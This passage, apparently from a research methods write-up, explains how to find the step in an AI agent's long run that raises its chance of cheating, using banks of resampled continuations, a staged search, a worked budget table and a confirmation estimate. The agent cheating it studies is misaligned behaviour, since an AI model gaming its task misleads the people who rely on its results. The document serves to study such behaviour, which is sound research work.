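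The researcher can correct for this by letting a random quarter of the stopped continuations run to the end. If the predicted cheating rate in that quarter was 80 percent and the actual rate was 70 percent, the researcher should lower the predicted rate among all stopped continuations by 10 points. Finishing a quarter of them would reduce the saving on Tau2-Bench from 20 to about 15 percent, and the correction adds noise. For a single explanation, the remaining saving hardly justifies the extra complication.

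### A complete budget

An agent cheats in a 200-step run, and the budget for studying it is 500 full runs. The plan is to search from coarse to fine with 50 continuations per bank, then confirm the result with 100 continuations.

| Stage | New banks | Continuations per bank | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight segments of 25 steps | 8 | 50 | 225 |
| Five parts of one segment | 4 | 50 | 87.5 |
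| Five single steps | 4 | 50 | 87.5 |
| Confirmation of one step | 2 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Total | 18 | | 487.5 |

Banks of 50 at every step would take 5,025 runs. Suppose the eight banks of the first stage give cheating rates of 0.48, 0.52, 0.46, 0.50, 0.54, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.96. Before step 1, the rate is already about half, so there is something to explain. The rate rises by 0.34 between the banks before steps 101 and 126, which is about four standard errors, and every other change is small enough to be noise. If the rate had climbed by a similar amount in every segment, the researcher would stop here after 225 runs and report that the influence is spread out.

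The second stage draws banks before steps 106, 111, 116 and 121. Their cheating rates are 0.50, 0.56, 0.86 and 0.84, so the change happens in steps 111 to 115. The third stage draws banks before steps 112, 113, 114 and 115, with rates of 0.54, 0.58, 0.84 and 0.88. Step 113 seems to have raised the cheating rate by 0.26.

Before the second stage, the researcher could also redraw the next response 20 times at each of the segment's 25 steps. That takes 500 agent steps, or 2.5 full runs, which fits in the remaining budget. If the environment is deterministic, steps where all 20 responses repeat the original action are unlikely to have high importance, so the researcher can place the new banks around the steps where some responses differ. In some runs, a few banks would then replace the second and third stages.

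To confirm the result, the researcher samples 100 new continuations from before step 113 and 100 from before step 114. Suppose 61 of the first set cheat and 82 of the second. The researcher reports an importance of 0.21 for step 113, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.33, and leaves out the earlier estimate of 0.26 because it helped select the step.
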